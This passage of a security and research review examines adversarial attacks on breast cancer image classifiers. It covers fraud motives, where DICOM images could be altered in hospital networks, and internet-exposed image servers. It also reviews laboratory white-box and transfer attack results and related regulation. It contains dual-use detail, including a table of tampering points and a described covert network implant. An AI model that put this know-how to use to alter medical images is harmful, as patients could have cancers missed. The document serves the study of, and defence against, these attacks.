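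Samuel Finlayson, the first author of both papers, was more doubtful about images. In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), he wrote that attacks on imaging systems were not "that realistic today", because he could find no insurer or regulator that used image classifiers for approvals. He thought doctors would hesitate to submit an overtly fake image but would feel comfortable rotating a real one or picking the most favourable of several. He also counted these choices as adversarial, since the sender chooses the input to get a particular answer. He doubted that anyone would use these attacks to injure patients, because pacemaker hacks had been possible for over a decade and few people seemed motivated to carry them out.

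A fraudster might perturb a mammogram because simpler frauds are easier for an investigator to detect. If a clinic bills for a cancer that isn't there, an auditor who asks for the mammogram will see a healthy breast. If the clinic sends another woman's mammogram, the insurer can compare it with the patient's earlier images. Finlayson and colleagues point out that retinas, X-rays and skin are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so software could detect an image that was swapped or submitted before. A perturbed image passes both checks because it is the patient's own. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues therefore expect fraudsters to swap images first and turn to perturbations only after insurers start checking identity.

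A clinic could use adversarial images to support fraudulent insurance claims only if several conditions held at once. The insurer must rely on a classifier, and the clinic must know enough about that classifier to fool it. The investigator must also have no access to an untouched copy of the image, because subtracting one file from the other would expose the change. A human auditor who looked at the perturbed mammogram would still see a benign breast and might ask why the woman had a biopsy, so the fraud would work best on borderline cases. Submitting false billing codes will remain easier until insurers make payment depend on an image classifier.

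### From the X-ray machine to the AI server

Hospitals send mammograms as DICOM files. DICOM is the standard that defines the file format and how machines exchange the files. The X-ray machine passes the image to a technician's workstation, which sends it over the hospital network to the central archive, called the picture archiving and communication system (PACS). Radiologists open copies from the archive. Computer-aided detection programs process the same studies, as the security company TrendAI describes in *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*. These programs may run inside the hospital or on a company's server elsewhere.

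Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) mapped this network in *CT-GAN*, using the technical literature and their own surveys of hospitals. They were studying software that adds tumours to CT scans or removes them, but an attacker could add an invisible perturbation at the same points in the network. The table combines their map with Finlayson and colleagues' idea of tampering with the camera.

| Where | How someone could change the image | Who receives the changed version |
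|---|---|---|
| At the camera | Fix a patterned sticker to the lens (suggested for eye cameras) | Everyone |
| Technician's workstation | Act as an insider, or exploit a software flaw | Everyone |
| Cable between workstation and archive | Hide a small device that edits files as they pass | Everyone |
| Archive | Use a stolen password, or a server left open to the internet | Everyone who opens the image afterwards |
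| Radiologist's computer | Infect it with malware | Mainly that radiologist |
| AI server | Break in at the hospital or the company | The AI program |

If an attacker alters an image on the AI server, the archive still holds a clean original for comparison, but not if the attacker alters it earlier on the route. Someone who controls the AI server could change the score it returns instead of altering the image, and someone with full control of the archive could edit the stored result. Perturbations make most sense for someone who supplies images but does not control the program that reads them, such as a clinic that sends its mammograms to an insurer or outside company.

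Outsiders can still get into a radiology department, as Mirsky and colleagues showed in a test at one hospital, with its permission. They waited one night until cleaners opened the doors, found the CT scanner's room and connected a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, between the scanner's workstation and the archive network. They had glued a 3D-printed logo of the scanner's manufacturer to the device, and they hid it under a floor panel. The installation took 30 seconds, and they could then control the device by Wi-Fi from the waiting room, about 20 metres away.

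The team scanned a medical dummy to see what the device could read. One copy of the images went to an internal web viewer with no encryption. Another went to the archive over a connection that was supposed to be encrypted, but its contents were readable too. Within ten minutes the team had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members. Hospital staff and the archive's supplier told them that encrypting this internal traffic was not common practice, partly because old scanners and databases cannot handle it.

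The test covered one CT scanner at one hospital, so it does not establish how many mammography units are equally exposed. It showed that a stranger with half a minute in the right room could have gained access to every scan from that machine. To add a perturbation, an attacker in that position would have to alter each file before the archive received it. A universal perturbation would suit this well because it is computed in advance, so the attacker's device would only have to add a stored pattern to each image.

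### Image servers open to the internet

Attackers can reach some hospitals' and clinics' image servers without visiting, because the servers are connected directly to the internet. Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 DICOM servers and 842 archive servers with a quick search of Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. TrendAI also used Shodan in November and December 2025 and counted 3,627 DICOM servers in more than 100 countries, a third of them in the United States. Only five used the port reserved for encrypted DICOM traffic, although some of the others may encrypt theirs on a different port.

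*Is That Really My X-Ray?* (Yaben, Elzer and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful count of DICOM servers exposed on the internet. The researchers scanned the internet's older and more common address range (IPv4) three times in January 2026 and found 6,646 addresses that seemed to offer DICOM services. They removed 2,625 that gave malformed replies or looked like decoys set up to attract hackers. For example, they discarded any address that offered DICOM on more than three ports, since a real hospital machine rarely does. Of the 4,021 that remained, 42 refused the connection. The other 3,979 accepted it without a password or encryption, and 1,551 of them ran software with known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely.

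These totals can't establish a trend because the methods differ. Including the decoys would have raised the January 2026 figure by two thirds. However, Yaben and colleagues checked only five ports from a single location and describe their results as a lower bound. About half of the services they reached in January were unreachable by April. They suspect that most had changed address or were temporary, and that few owners had deliberately closed them.

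Access to an open server is also not enough to alter a diagnosis. The DICOM standard has a command for storing files on a server, and a stranger could use it to insert a false image if nobody has restricted it. For ethical reasons, Yaben and colleagues sent only a greeting and an echo request, so they did not test whether the servers would accept false images or release real ones. It is unclear how many of the servers hold mammograms or send images to a classifier. Many slide scanners in pathology save files in their manufacturers' own formats, so a search for DICOM servers would miss most tissue archives.

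Britain seems less exposed than the United States. The security firm Rapid7 found just over 30 UK systems responding on the main DICOM port (*Your MRI is Online*, last updated in March 2026), while TrendAI found 75 across all ports.

### What a wrong answer would do in the clinic

The harm from a reversed answer depends on what the clinic does with it. Most AI for mammograms assists a human reader, according to *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (Nam, Fensore and colleagues, 2026). It typically serves as the second reader in programmes where two people would otherwise examine each mammogram. At least one system has obtained certification to clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist looking at them.

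In the previous section's example, 59 of 10,000 screened women had cancer, and screening detected it in 51 of them. We can assume that a radiologist found those 51 cases as first reader and that an AI program, as second reader, would catch four of the other eight. If an attacker made the program call all 59 cases normal, the clinic would miss those four. It may also miss a few of the 51, because a third reader usually decides when the first two disagree, and might accept the program's answer. Reader studies have found that wrong advice can also sway a radiologist who sees the program's answer before deciding. False alarms from an attacked second reader would mostly add to the third reader's work, though some would lead to unnecessary recalls.

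If a triage score only sets the order in which radiologists read mammograms, a false "normal" delays detection of a cancer by hours or days, and a false alarm moves a healthy woman up the queue. If the score decides whether a mammogram gets one reader or two, a false "normal" removes one chance of catching the cancer. Some screening programmes might prefer to let the classifier raise an image's priority but never lower it, which would remove most of an attacker's ability to hide a cancer.

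The autonomous role is the most dangerous for missed cancers. If the program in the example had been clearing low-risk exams on its own, and the attacker had made it clear all 59 cancers, no radiologist would have seen those women's images. The US recommends a mammogram every two years from age 40 to 74, so the next chance to find the tumour could be two years away. A false alarm does much less harm here because it only sends the exam to a radiologist, who would have read it anyway without the program.

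An attacker who doesn't know which women have cancer would have to alter nearly every exam to hide all 59, and staff might notice that the program was suddenly clearing almost everyone. Tampering with one particular woman's images would be as hard to spot as hiding a few cancers in the earlier example.

### Confirmed incidents

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote in March 2019 that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge adversarial attack in health care. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), the Harvard institute where two of them worked, added that such attacks had not yet had a significant real-world impact in any field. The later records described here contain no confirmed case either. The 2024 hospital attacks listed by Yaben and colleagues involved ransomware, which led to cancelled procedures and diverted ambulances. Yaben and colleagues also describe theft of patient records as a common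 result. The alleged frauds of 2026 involve false claims and unnecessary care.

There is thus no confirmed incident outside the laboratory, involving breast images or any others. This is less reassuring than it would be for ransomware, whose victims know they have been attacked. A hospital that found a wrong AI answer would probably blame an ordinary error unless it had kept an untouched copy of the image and compared the two.

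### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medical software and advises manufacturers on what to submit. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, lists "model evasion" as a cybersecurity threat, alongside data poisoning and model theft, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*. Evasion is the security term for the kind of attack described so far.

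The FDA's draft is not in force, and even the final version would only be advice. In April 2026 the head of the agency's device centre told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the FDA was still working through comments. On 22 October 2026 the security company Blue Goat Cyber still described the text as a draft whose proposals were not current requirements.

US law imposes general security duties on makers of "cyber devices", broadly those with software that can connect to the internet. Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires these makers to show the FDA how they will handle security flaws. The FDA issued its final guidance on device security, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), in February. Better passwords and encryption would stop the intruder with the Raspberry Pi, but they would not stop a clinic from perturbing its own images before sending them.

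Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to "adversarial examples". The article doesn't specify a perturbation size or a minimum accuracy under attack, so standards organizations and the bodies that certify devices will have to decide how much robustness is enough.

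Software that helps diagnose cancer will normally count as high-risk, but the duty does not apply to it yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It moved the deadline for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to a table in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

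Article 15 also requires systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs. A clinic that sends perturbed mammograms to an insurer has permission to send images, so it may not fit that description. The clause on adversarial examples is not limited to unauthorised parties, and a manufacturer whose customers have a financial interest in the output would be wise to plan for attacks by those customers too.

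## Experiments in which the attacker has full access to the model

Nobody has confirmed an attack on a cancer classifier used in a hospital, so the evidence that one could succeed comes from laboratories. In the most common kind of experiment, researchers attack a classifier they trained themselves. They have its weights and can add the perturbation directly to its input. An outside attacker would rarely have either advantage. Some of these experiments are much more informative than others, depending on how many images the researchers used, how strong their attack was and how they counted errors.

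### Mammograms

Yilmaz believed his 2020 attack on a mammogram classifier was the first. He trained a small network with two convolutional layers on DDSM images scaled to 256 by 256 pixels, then attacked it with FGSM at ε from 0.01 to 0.1 (about 2.5 to 25 grey levels) and at some larger values meant to show obvious damage. Accuracy fell, but he gives the results only as graphs.

The network labelled seven of its ten test images correctly before the attack, so its true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere from 35% to 93%. If it answered "normal" every time, which is consistent with its score, it had found no cancers for the attack to hide, and the attack could only have caused false alarms. Yilmaz also didn't test random noise of the same strength, 25 grey levels, which might have disrupted such a small network too.

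The experiment used the structural similarity index, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images, to measure how visible the changes were. A high value means the images are alike by that formula, but no radiologist looked at them. The experiment shows that FGSM can be run on mammograms, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of how often the attack works.

Joel and colleagues at Yale ran a much larger test, using 1,696 lesions from CBIS-DDSM. They shrank the crops to 116 by 116 pixels and trained VGG16, a standard network with 13 convolutional layers, to separate cancerous lesions from the rest. They kept a third of the images for testing and don't mention keeping each patient's images in the same set. Every accuracy they report for the full mammogram test set matches a whole number of images out of 560, so the set almost certainly held 560 crops, half of them cancerous.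 At that size, an accuracy of 76% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way.

The table converts their percentages back into images.

| Perturbation size (ε) | Correct after FGSM, of 560 | Correct after PGD, of 560 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 428 (76.4%) | 428 (76.4%) |
| 0.001 | 263 (47.0%) | 254 (45.4%) |
| 0.002 | 168 (30.0%) | 155 (27.7%) |
| 0.004 | 137 (24.5%) | 134 (23.9%) |
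| 0.006 | 134 (23.9%) | 132 (23.6%) |

At ε = 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level, accuracy was already below the 50% expected from guessing on a balanced set. On mammograms, the one-step FGSM attack and PGD differed by at most 13 misclassified images at every perturbation size, although PGD was far stronger on the same team's brain scans. The mammogram network's score therefore seems to change almost linearly over such small perturbations.

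After PGD, the network classified 132 images correctly, the same number it had originally misclassified. As noted earlier, this is a sign that the attack reversed every answer. The two counts also match for the brain MRI model. The team made its adversarial images with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library. According to the documentation, the library's FGSM routine attacks the model's own predictions unless the user supplies the true labels. This default guards against "label leaking", in which a network trained on one-step attacks learns to infer the correct label from the perturbation.

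Joel and colleagues call *y* the "target label" and don't say whether they used the true labels. If they did, two exact matches would be an odd coincidence. Only two of the 428 correct answers seem to have stayed correct under the attack at ε = 0.004, so the familiar figure of 23.9% probably understates the attack's effect.

The size of the changes is also uncertain, because the team rescaled the pixels to unit variance but its attack formulas keep pixel values between 0 and 1. If ε was measured in standard deviations, and one standard deviation was a fifth of the brightness range, then ε = 0.004 would be only a fifth of a grey level. A change that small would be invisible, but rounding would erase most of it in an 8-bit file.

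The same team tried adversarial training on the mammogram network. Half of each training batch was ordinary crops, and the other half was crops perturbed by seven steps of PGD with ε = 0.002. When they attacked the retrained network with PGD at ε = 0.002, it labelled 355 of the 560 crops correctly, compared with 155 for the original network. The abstract reports this gain of 35.7 points alongside the results for ε = 0.004, but the supplementary table shows that it was measured at ε = 0.002. The gain shrank as the test perturbations grew. When the training perturbations were too large, the network did not learn at all.

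If the attack again targeted the network's own predictions, 355 overstates how many correct answers survived, because some of those crops may have been mistakes that the attack corrected. For example, if the retrained network classified 420 crops correctly before the attack, and the attack corrected half of its 140 errors, only 285 of the 420 correct answers would have survived, or 51% of the set instead of 63%. The tables don't give the retrained network's accuracy on unaltered mammograms, so a reader can't tell how much the retraining lowered it. Joel and colleagues published the journal version in 2022.

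In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) used 9,173 mammograms at 1024 by 1024 pixels. These are closer to the images that clinics use and have about 78 times as many pixels as the Yale crops. They set aside a fifth for testing and trained five copies of a ResNet50, a 50-layer network, with each of seven training methods. They tested the networks with a 20-step PGD attack computed against the true labels, so a network fooled on every image would score zero, which avoids the problem in the Yale figures. They report that their own method, which mixes perturbed images with ordinary distortions during training, resisted attacks best.

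Their perturbation sizes can't be compared directly with those in other studies, because the same ε can allow attacks of very different strength depending on how it is measured and on the image size. For mammograms they trained with ε = 0.15, which they describe as small. As a limit on each pixel, that would allow changes of 38 grey levels, which would be plainly visible. They may instead have used the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which they name as the usual measure in their formula. In that case, a change spread evenly over a million pixels would move each pixel by 0.15/1024 ≈ 0.00015, or about a twenty-seventh of a grey level. The same ε on a 224 × 224 image would allow more than four times as much change per pixel.

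### Breast tissue

Foote and colleagues attacked a classifier of breast tissue tiles from PanNuke. Each tile was 224 pixels, or about 56 micrometres, wide. They labelled tiles with at least five tumour cells positive and tiles with none negative, and excluded those with one to four, which would probably have been the easiest to get misclassified by an attack. The classifier was a ResNet-18 pre-trained on everyday photographs. They tested it with three-fold cross-validation, training on two thirds of the tiles and testing on the other, in rotation. They balanced the thirds by class but don't mention keeping tiles from the same slide or patient in the same third.

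Their version of PGD followed the gradient itself instead of only its sign, and it stopped when the label had flipped with enough confidence. They repeated the attack under several kinds of limit. When they limited how much any pixel could change, every attack succeeded with a maximum change of half a grey level. When they limited how many pixels could change, the attack consistently succeeded by changing a fifth of them.

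Half a grey level is the smallest change that could alter a stored pixel value. A pixel allowed to move by up to half a level will often move by less, and saving the tile as an 8-bit file would erase those smaller changes. The team doesn't mention saving the altered tiles and loading them again, so its result applies to pixel values in memory. An attacker working on files might need a full grey level, which would still be invisible.

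Foote and colleagues used a similar calculation to make the universal perturbation, the single pattern that flipped 319 of 376 new tumour tiles (84.8%). They adjusted the pattern after each training tile to raise the loss across the whole set rather than on one image. It flipped 619 of the 702 tumour tiles used to make it (88.2%), a rate only slightly higher than on new tiles, so the weakness it exploited in the network evidently did not depend on those particular tiles. The team saw no artefacts in the altered tiles, but their text doesn't give the size of the pattern.

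Such a pattern would matter more if many classifiers shared one network. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) tests this kind of attack on pathology foundation models, whose features feed smaller classifiers. For each model, the researchers trained a linear classifier on features from unaltered tiles, then measured how far its accuracy fell when they added the pattern. Their first test used 100,000 tiles of colorectal tissue, so it is only indirect evidence about breast cancer. It still suggests a practical danger, because an attacker can download a public foundation model and study it with full access even if the developer keeps the small classifier secret.

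#### A pathologist's labels

Foote and colleagues also checked whether the perturbations would change a pathologist's answer. They chose 20 tumour tiles that the network labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. They made two sets, each with the 20 originals and 20 altered versions, and asked one pathologist to apply the same rule of five tumour cells without seeing the dataset's labels.

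| | Originals called tumour, of 20 | Altered tiles called tumour, of 20 | Altered tiles the network called tumour, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 17 | 18 | 0 |
| Set 2 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The pathologist's labels hardly changed, while the network, by construction, misclassified every altered tile. This is good evidence that the attack did not remove the visible signs of tumour. It is weaker evidence for the team's claim that the changes were imperceptible, because the pathologist was labelling tiles, not looking for tampering. All the tiles contained tumour, so the test couldn't show whether a person would mistake altered healthy tissue for tumour. It also involved only one pathologist.

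#### Inside the attacked network

To see how the attack affected the network, Foote and colleagues plotted the features from the second-last layer in two dimensions. Altered tumour tiles were closer to genuine tumour-free tiles than to unaltered tumour tiles. During one attack, the tile's position moved steadily from one group to the other. They take this as evidence that the perturbation makes the network compute features typical of the opposite class. Noise that only scrambled the features would not be expected to move them there. Plotting many features in two dimensions distorts distances, so this evidence is suggestive but not precise.

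The team also drew saliency maps, which colour the pixels that most affect the network's output. On unaltered tiles, the maps highlighted the tumour cells, which made the network look trustworthy even though attacks could still fool it. When an attack made the network miss a tumour, the highlighted area shifted away from those cells. A pathologist who saw the shifted map might notice that it highlighted the wrong area, but the team did not test this.

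#### A defence based on noise

In *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Breast Cancer Deep Learning Systems*, Li and Liu (2023) attacked a classifier of BreakHis microscope images. They took a DenseNet-121 network trained on chest X-rays and retrained it to separate benign from malignant tumours. They report that FGSM cut its accuracy from 98.90% to 10.99%. For a second network, trained on images with added random noise, accuracy fell from 96.70% to 27.47%.

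These four percentages correspond to 90, 10, 88 and 25 correct answers on the 91 malignant images in the test set; they don't fit the full set of 156. This agrees with Li and Liu's description of attacking breast cancer images, and it means that their "accuracy" under attack is sensitivity. Their overall accuracies before the attack, 98.72% and 98.08%, correspond to 154 and 153 correct answers out of 156. Subtracting the correctly classified malignant images from these totals gives the number of benign images classified correctly.

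| Network | Benign correct, of 65 | Malignant correct, of 91 | Malignant correct after FGSM, of 91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 64 | 90 | 10 |
| Training with noise | 65 | 88 | 25 |

The attack hid 80 of the 90 cancers that the standard network had found and 63 of the 88 that the noise-trained one had found. The results do not show how often it could make a benign tumour look malignant. The noise-trained network found 15 more cancers than the standard one under attack, but two fewer without an attack. Li and Liu consider this proof that the defended network is more secure, but acknowledge that the gain may not look substantial. They tested only the one-step attack and give no value for ε. A stronger attack such as PGD might remove most of the difference.

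Data leakage may have inflated the clean accuracy of nearly 99%. Li and Liu split 1,547 images into training, validation and test sets in a ratio of about 80:10:10, and they do not describe separating the images by patient. If the images came from all 82 BreakHis patients and the split was random, the training set would contain about 15 images from the same patient as a typical test image.

#### Confident answers and weaker attacks

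Kovalev and Voynov used far more tissue. Their breast classifier, an InceptionV3 network, was 97% accurate on tiles of 256 by 256 pixels. They attacked it, along with seven classifiers for ovarian tissue, thyroid tissue and chest X-rays, at ε from 0.02 to 0.20. The smallest ε is about five grey levels, ten times the change that flipped the classification of every tile in Foote and colleagues' study. Kovalev and Voynov rightly measured success only on images that the classifiers had labelled correctly before the attack.

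The drop in success above 95% confidence was clearest for ovarian tissue, so the finding is weaker for breast than the paper's general conclusion suggests. Part of it may also come from their version of PGD. It moves each pixel in proportion to the gradient, while the standard version uses only the gradient's sign. If the quantity they differentiate is the probability *p*, then for a classifier with two classes

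$$\nabla_x p = p(1-p)\,\nabla_x s$$

where *s* is the score that the sigmoid turns into *p*. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, 0.0475 when *p* is 0.95, and about 0.001 when *p* is 0.999. For the same gradient of the score, the first step on an image at 99.9% is 250 times smaller than on one at 50%. The attack might run out of steps before it got anywhere. Taking the sign removes the factor, because multiplying a number by a positive amount doesn't change its sign.

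Images that the model classifies confidently need larger changes, but this experiment can't separate that effect from the slowness of the attack, and a clinic shouldn't treat a confident answer as a safe one. The same design could explain why Kovalev and Voynov found tissue images less sensitive than X-rays to increases in the limit ε, since raising the limit would change nothing if the small steps never reached it.

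They also tested whether more training data would help. They retrained the network on increasingly large samples of the breast tiles and attacked it each time, and found no clear relation between training set size and the attack's success. This is not strong evidence, because they used one network design and one rather weak attack, but it does not support the hope that a larger dataset alone would solve the problem.

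In *Attacking CNNs in Histopathology with SNAP*, Kumar, Sharma and Narayan (2024) trained an adversarial patch, a visible pattern that covers part of the image. SNAP stands for "sporadic and naturalistic adversarial patch", and the patch is presumably meant to look like something that belongs on the slide. It lowered the accuracy of a ResNet50 that detects metastasis, the spread of cancer, in lymph node tissue by 27%. For a network that started at 90%, this would mean a drop to 63% if the figure is in percentage points, or to about 66% if it is a share of the original accuracy.

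A patch can cause a network to misclassify an image by adding misleading texture or by covering the tumour. Covering the tumour matters a great deal in small tiles, where a few cells may determine the label. To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to measure how much accuracy falls with an untrained patch of the same size in the same place. Only the further drop caused by the trained patch counts as an adversarial effect.

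*How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?* (2025) tested models trained on tissue images paired with text, such as PLIP and CONCH, which can label a tile by choosing the description that fits it best. FGSM at ε = 0.01, about 2.5 grey levels, hardly affected them, which appears at first to contradict the other tissue studies. Accuracy fell by up to 14% at ε = 0.1 and by up to 20% at ε = 0.3, which is about 77 grey levels and would be visible to anybody. The models lost less accuracy on tasks with few classes than on tasks with many.

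The benchmark doesn't establish that these models are harder to attack, though they may be. With large values of ε, FGSM can overshoot the region where the model would have made a mistake. A multi-step attack that found no adversarial examples at ε = 0.01 would be much stronger evidence of robustness. Until someone reports such a result, the small drops in performance could be due to a weak attack as easily as to robust models.

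### How far the worst case reaches

If PGD flips a tile, a harmful perturbation of that size certainly exists for that network, but if an attack fails, another might still succeed. Foote and colleagues' finding that every tile flipped is therefore firmer than any result in which some images did not flip. Their finding is specific to the network they trained, however. A second network trained on the same tiles from a different random start would have different weights, and one trained on another hospital's slides could differ more. Training five networks for each method, as Martínez-Martínez and colleagues did, at least shows how much the results vary between training runs.

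Another reason for such experiments, according to Foote and colleagues, is to check whether small changes to a slide can disrupt a classifier. Compression, rescanning and differences in staining all alter a slide slightly, and no test set can include every variation. Joel and colleagues also present their work as a measure of stability.

Resistance to attacks and resistance to ordinary variation are less closely connected than this suggests. Ordinary variation isn't aimed at the network's weaknesses, and in the linear example at the start, random changes had about 1/388 of the effect of aligned ones. A network can fail every PGD test and still work well on images from a new scanner, or resist PGD and fail when the contrast changes, which is why Martínez-Martínez and colleagues tested PGD and contrast changes separately.

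In the Yale experiments, the mammogram crops that were easiest to flip were also more likely to be misclassified without an attack. Before the attack, the network classified 62% (69 of 112) of the easiest fifth correctly, compared with 80.1% of the rest. Joel and colleagues suggest sending such images to a radiologist. But the crops that flip most easily are mostly those that score near the threshold, so a clinic might find nearly the same images from the network's ordinary scores, without running an attack. The team did not compare the two methods.

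None of these experiments tested a complete attack on a hospital's software. The Yale attack, for example, altered an image that had already been cropped. Someone tampering with the stored mammogram would have to predict where the program would crop it, and the perturbation would have to survive the shrinking and rounding described earlier. An attacker who knew the program well could account for these steps.

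The attacker would need the model's weights. An employee of the manufacturer might have them, and so might a hospital that runs the program on its own computers. A clinic sending mammograms to an insurer normally would not have them. To estimate the risk from such a clinic, researchers would have to alter full-size mammogram files, send them through a working product and count how many patients' results changed.

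## Experiments in which the attacker cannot see inside the model

An attacker without the model's weights, such as a clinic that sends mammograms to an insurer's program, can either transfer an attack from a surrogate model or use a query attack. In a query attack, the clinic submits many slightly different versions of one image, reads the score returned for each and keeps the changes that move the score in the desired direction.

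A transfer attack gives the program's owner no warning before the altered image arrives, but the attacker has to guess how the developer built the program and what data they trained it on. A query attack avoids this guesswork, but it works only if the program returns a score and the operator doesn't notice thousands of nearly identical images.

### Why perturbations carry over between models

A classifier's decision boundary separates the images it labels "cancer" from those it labels "not cancer". Bortsova and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which the boundaries of different networks were on average closer to each other than to the images. If so, a perturbation that pushes an image across the surrogate's boundary will often also push it across the target's.

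The linear classifier from the start of this report shows how good the surrogate has to be. Suppose all weights have the same size, and the surrogate's weights have the same sign as the target's for a share *q* of the pixel values. The attacker moves every pixel value in the direction that lowers the surrogate's score. That lowers the target's score for a share *q* of the values and raises it for the rest, so the target's score falls by

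$$\Delta s = \varepsilon \, m \, n \, (2q - 1)$$

where *m* is the mean absolute weight and *n* the number of pixel values, as before. With one grey level of change, the fall was 6.0 when the attacker knew every sign. If the surrogate has three quarters of the signs right, the fall is 3.0, which still takes a cancer scored at 95% to just under 50%. If it has 60% right, the attacker needs about two and a half grey levels to do the same. At 50%, which is chance, the attack does nothing. An attacker can therefore make up for a poor surrogate with a larger perturbation, until the perturbation becomes visible.

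### Transfer between classifiers of lymph node tissue

Bortsova and colleagues measured how well attacks transfer between models on PatchCamelyon, with chest X-rays and retinal photographs for comparison. They used two standard convolutional networks, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. They split the 294,912 development tiles in half, with no patient in both halves, and tested on the official 32,768 test tiles. The attacker in their experiments can alter the image but cannot query the target model or obtain its weights. They attacked with FGSM and with 20 steps of PGD, and mostly report the average of the two.

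They chose the perturbation size more carefully than most, using the largest one at which the changes still looked subtle in all three kinds of image when the first authors compared originals and altered copies side by side. This was an ε of 0.02 on a brightness scale from −1 to 1, which is 0.01 of the full range, or about two and a half grey levels. In the tissue images, the changes were almost imperceptible. The team acknowledges that a blinded test with medical experts would have been better.

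On unaltered tiles the classifiers had an AUC of 0.87. The table gives the AUC after the attack, grouped by how closely the surrogate resembled the target. "Random start" models were trained from random weights, and "pre-trained" models from weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

| Target and surrogate | Same architecture | Different architecture |
|---|---|---|
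| Same training tiles, both random start | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Same training tiles, both pre-trained | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Same training tiles, random target, pre-trained surrogate | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Same training tiles, pre-trained target, random surrogate | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Separate training tiles, both random start | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Separate tiles, half as many for the surrogate, both random start | 0.65 | 0.71 |

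An AUC of 0.41 is worse than chance. The attack was much weaker when the attacker had the right training tiles but the wrong architecture. It reduced the AUC only to 0.71, so the classifier still ranked tiles much better than chance.

These figures are for an attacker who lowers the scores of tumour tiles and raises those of healthy ones. An attacker who wanted only false alarms would leave the tumour tiles alone, and the AUC would fall less. The AUC also doesn't measure how many tiles would change label at a clinic's chosen threshold.

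To check that the adversarial pattern, and not noise in general, caused the drop in performance, the team moved each perturbation's pixel changes to random positions. This is a stricter control than ordinary random noise because it keeps exactly the same changes. On tissue images, the AUC stayed at 0.87 at every perturbation size they tried, up to nearly eight grey levels. On retinal photographs, shuffled FGSM noise of that largest size cut the AUC from 0.86 to 0.73, so part of the apparent transfer there came from general damage to the image.

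### Pre-training and separate training data

Pre-training on ImageNet made it easier to transfer attacks between models for retinal images and chest X-rays, but harder for tissue images. One would expect easier transfer, because developers and attackers can start from the same ImageNet weights.

| | Retinas | Chest X-rays | PatchCamelyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before attack, random start | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
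| AUC before attack, pre-trained | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| After attack, same architecture, both random start | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| After attack, same architecture, both pre-trained | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| After attack, different architecture, both random start | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| After attack, different architecture, both pre-trained | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Bortsova and colleagues noticed that pre-training increased attack transfer most on the datasets where it most improved classification. It raised the AUC by 0.08 on retinal images and 0.03 on chest X-rays, but did not raise it on tissue images. They suggest that a network keeps more of its ImageNet features when those features are useful, and that two networks that keep the same features have similar decision boundaries. Identical starting weights could also make networks alike, but pre-training increased transfer even between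 Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, which cannot share starting weights. The explanation based on retained features rests on only three datasets. It accounts for why transfer did not increase on tissue images, but not for why pre-training made the tissue classifiers harder to attack.

The reversal also disappeared when the target had little training data. The team trained targets on about 15,000 tiles and attacked them with surrogates trained on 147,456 different ones. The attack lowered the scores of pre-trained targets from 0.79 to 0.73 and those of random-start targets from 0.81 to 0.78. Both drops were small, but the pre-trained targets now lost more. The PatchCamelyon result is therefore not a reason to think that ImageNet weights protect a tissue classifier.

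When the target and surrogate had the same architecture, training them on separate data raised the AUC after the attack from 0.41 to 0.67. When their architectures differed, it raised the AUC only from 0.71 to 0.74. Halving the surrogate's training data made no clear difference on tissue images but weakened the attack considerably on retinal images. Earlier black-box studies of medical images trained the target and surrogate on the same data, so they probably overstated the risk to a program trained on private images. The separate halves of the data in this experiment still came from the same two centres. A company's private slides might come from other scanners and laboratories, which could weaken transfer further.

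The 0.74 result in the first table applies to an attacker who knows neither the architecture nor the training data. The team concludes that medical systems may not be very easy to attack without inside access, because the perturbations became visible before they did the most damage. They advise developers of systems at risk to keep the network design and training data private, to prefer custom designs and private data where accuracy allows, and to add explicit defences. They still recommend publishing how the system was tested, so that outsiders can judge its safety.

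*Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology* (2025) also tested transfer between tissue classifiers, using each network in turn as surrogate and target. Networks trained with an existing method lost about 25 to 30% of their performance, while those trained with the paper's adversarial method lost 3 to 4%.

### Mammograms compared with last year's

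Radiologists compare a new mammogram with earlier ones, and some programs now do the same. This could make an attack harder, because the earlier image is already in the archive and the attacker can alter only the new one. Zhou, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Mammogram Exam-based Breast Cancer Diagnosis Models*, tested whether it does at the University of Pittsburgh on 590 women, 293 with biopsy-proven cancer and 297 without. Each woman had a current exam and a normal one from about a year earlier. They used one view per woman, taken from above, at 350 × 400 pixels.

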